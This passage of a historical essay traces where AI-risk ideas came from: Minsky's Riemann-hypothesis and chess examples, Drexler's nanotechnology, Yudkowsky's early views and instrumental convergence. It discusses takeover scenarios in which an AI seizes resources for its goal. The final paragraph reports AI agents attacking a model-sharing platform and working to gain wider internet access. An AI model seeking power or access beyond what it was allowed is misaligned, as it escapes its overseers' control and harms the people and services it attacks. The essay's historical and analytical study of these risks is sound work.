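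Minsky's friendship with Ray Kurzweil did not involve Drexler. Kurzweil wrote to Minsky as a teenager in the early 1960s, and Minsky became his mentor, more than a decade before Drexler thought of assemblers. Joy's fear of robots came partly from Kurzweil, so one path from Minsky to Joy's essay did not depend on nanotechnology. The case for a similar path to Yudkowsky is weaker. Horgan had once taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, but Yudkowsky told him that the first superhuman minds were unlikely to come from people merging with machines, and that a good outcome would take hard work.

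### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

The best-known warning attributed to Minsky concerns an AI that is designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build the supercomputers it needs. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003) mentions the example in one sentence, which says Minsky "once suggested" it.

The earliest dated source found for the example is the Solar System version in *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, two years earlier. Yudkowsky wrote in the glossary that, as he recalled, he had first heard "this version" from Minsky in slightly different words. He did not say where or when, and his phrasing suggests that he knew of other versions. The Alignment Forum entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* changed this to a claim that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. Later accounts often drop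 the "possibly". Neither Yudkowsky nor the forum entry cites anything Minsky wrote.

Drexler's memory of the chess remark makes the attribution to Minsky more believable. The remark makes the same argument with a different goal, and Drexler placed the conversation about eleven years before Yudkowsky's glossary. His recollection is not completely independent, because he published it when the Riemann version was already well known, but he could not have taken the infant and the drink of water from that version. Minsky probably made the point more than once with different examples. The Riemann example depends on Yudkowsky's memory, unless Russell and Norvig heard it separately.

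Yudkowsky did not find the example very frightening in 2001. He thought it could happen in two ways. The AI might not think far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill people, but he argued that an AI clever enough to dismantle the Solar System would notice, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind would show up in the laboratory first. Or the programmers might make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, forgetting that they wanted the proof so that somebody could read it, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

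Yudkowsky also observed that many different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as surviving and becoming more capable, and said this was not a "killer problem" for Friendly AI. Writers on AI risk now call this *instrumental convergence* and often treat it as central. He therefore knew Minsky's example long before he accepted the conclusion most people now draw from it.

Mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026, and no machine seized the planet's resources in the process. This is poor evidence against the argument, which concerns a machine with the power to seize resources and no other goal to restrain it.

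### Four ideas and where they came from

Historians have several kinds of evidence for influence, all imperfect. A citation shows that a writer knew an earlier work, but people also cite works they found after forming their views. Shared membership shows that two people had a chance to talk. A recollection can reveal an unrecorded conversation, though memories become neater over time. The strictest test is whether a person could have found the idea anywhere else at the time, because if they couldn't, the link must have mattered.

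The belief that a mind is an engineering problem fails that last test. Drexler cited *The Society of Mind*, so Minsky's influence on him is certain, but Turing had made the case in 1950 and AI researchers had been acting on it ever since. Yudkowsky's views also resembled Minsky's. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky said that "the secret of intelligence is that there is no secret". Yudkowsky's "Law of Pragmatism" held that any kind of thinking simple enough to formalise mathematically is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. But Yudkowsky had found similar encouragement in Lenat's papers. Minsky spread this belief as a founder of AI, and would have done so even if he had never met Drexler.

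The origin of the millionfold speed-up is the best documented. Yudkowsky's glossary cites *Nanosystems* for a computer whose clock runs about a million times faster than a neuron can fire. (The ratio is actually five million, given a billion cycles a second and 200 firings a second.) The glossary also gives Drexler's figure of 10²¹ operations a second, so Yudkowsky very likely had Drexler's machine in mind when he used that number in March 2000.

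Even so, anyone who knew how fast neurons and transistors work could have made the comparison. When Yudkowsky spoke to Horgan, he argued from the brain's limits and did not mention Drexler's computer, which he no longer needed to make the point. He said that nerve signals travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation at a synapse gives off about a million times the minimum heat for an irreversible step of computation.

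The idea of extinction by accident came from several sources. According to both his emails and his memoirs, nanotechnology convinced Yudkowsky that everyone might die. That fear came from Drexler, whichever book or magazine Yudkowsky found it in. But Yudkowsky worried mostly about military replicators, which somebody would release on purpose. By his own account, he first heard the example of an AI that kills everyone while pursuing a harmless goal from Minsky. Wiener had made the general point in print in 1960, and Minsky had made it again in 1984. As Yudkowsky remembered it, thinking about optimisation while planning a story changed his mind in 2002. *Engines of Creation* may have made total extinction easier to imagine, but people did not need the book to apply the idea to AI.

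The remaining idea is the need to prepare before the technology exists. Good had called for this too, writing in 1970 that the safeguards for an ultraintelligent machine ought to be thoroughly discussed by 1980 and that somebody should start an association to consider them. Drexler and Peterson started one, though its first concern was nanotechnology. Yudkowsky joined it, studied its board when planning his own institute, and borrowed the term *design-ahead*. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* refers readers to *Engines of Creation* and calls nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI.

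This is the strongest case for Drexler's influence, because it is supported by a citation, a membership and Yudkowsky's own statements from the time. People could find the principle elsewhere, but a working organisation that they could join and copy was much rarer. Minsky had lent his name to that organisation from the start.

### Whether ancestry matters

None of this settles whether the ideas are true. Horgan had described the singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, and Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whatever computers turn out to be capable of. Bayes's theorem, a basic rule of probability, makes the point exact:

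odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(*E* | true) / *P*(*E* | false)

Here *E* is the discovery that escapists like the idea. If they would like it equally whether it was true or false, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change.

Although Minsky was distinguished, his support is evidence for a claim only to the extent that he was more likely to support true claims than false ones. That was plausible for claims about computing, but much less so for claims about chemistry.

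An online post, *Quote quiz drifting into dependence*, quoted a worry about machines and only afterwards named the writer as Kaczynski. The author said the aim was neither to discredit the view nor to promote its source. In the author's opinion, tracing an idea shows what evidence people had when they came to believe it and what evidence they could not have had. In 1986, for instance, Drexler had EURISKO and some facts about neurons, but no AI that could do the work of an engineer.

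Becker, Gebru and Torres can accept all this. A movement's history helps to explain why rich donors pay for research on one danger and not another. It can also be a good reason to re-examine arguments that people took on trust, but those arguments still need examining on their merits.

Who influenced whom matters when someone appeals to the number of clever people who have shared a fear. Minsky had asked in his foreword for several independent supports at each step of a long argument. Turing, Wiener, Good, Minsky and Drexler count as fewer than five independent sources, because Good had worked with Turing, Minsky had read Wiener, and Drexler had talked to Minsky. None of them had seen a machine that could do what they feared.

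Researchers can now examine actual AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of METR's investigation into the agents, said that September that they had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to them. This is direct evidence, from one group of agents, of the tendency in Minsky's chess example, and it doesn't depend on his having given that example.
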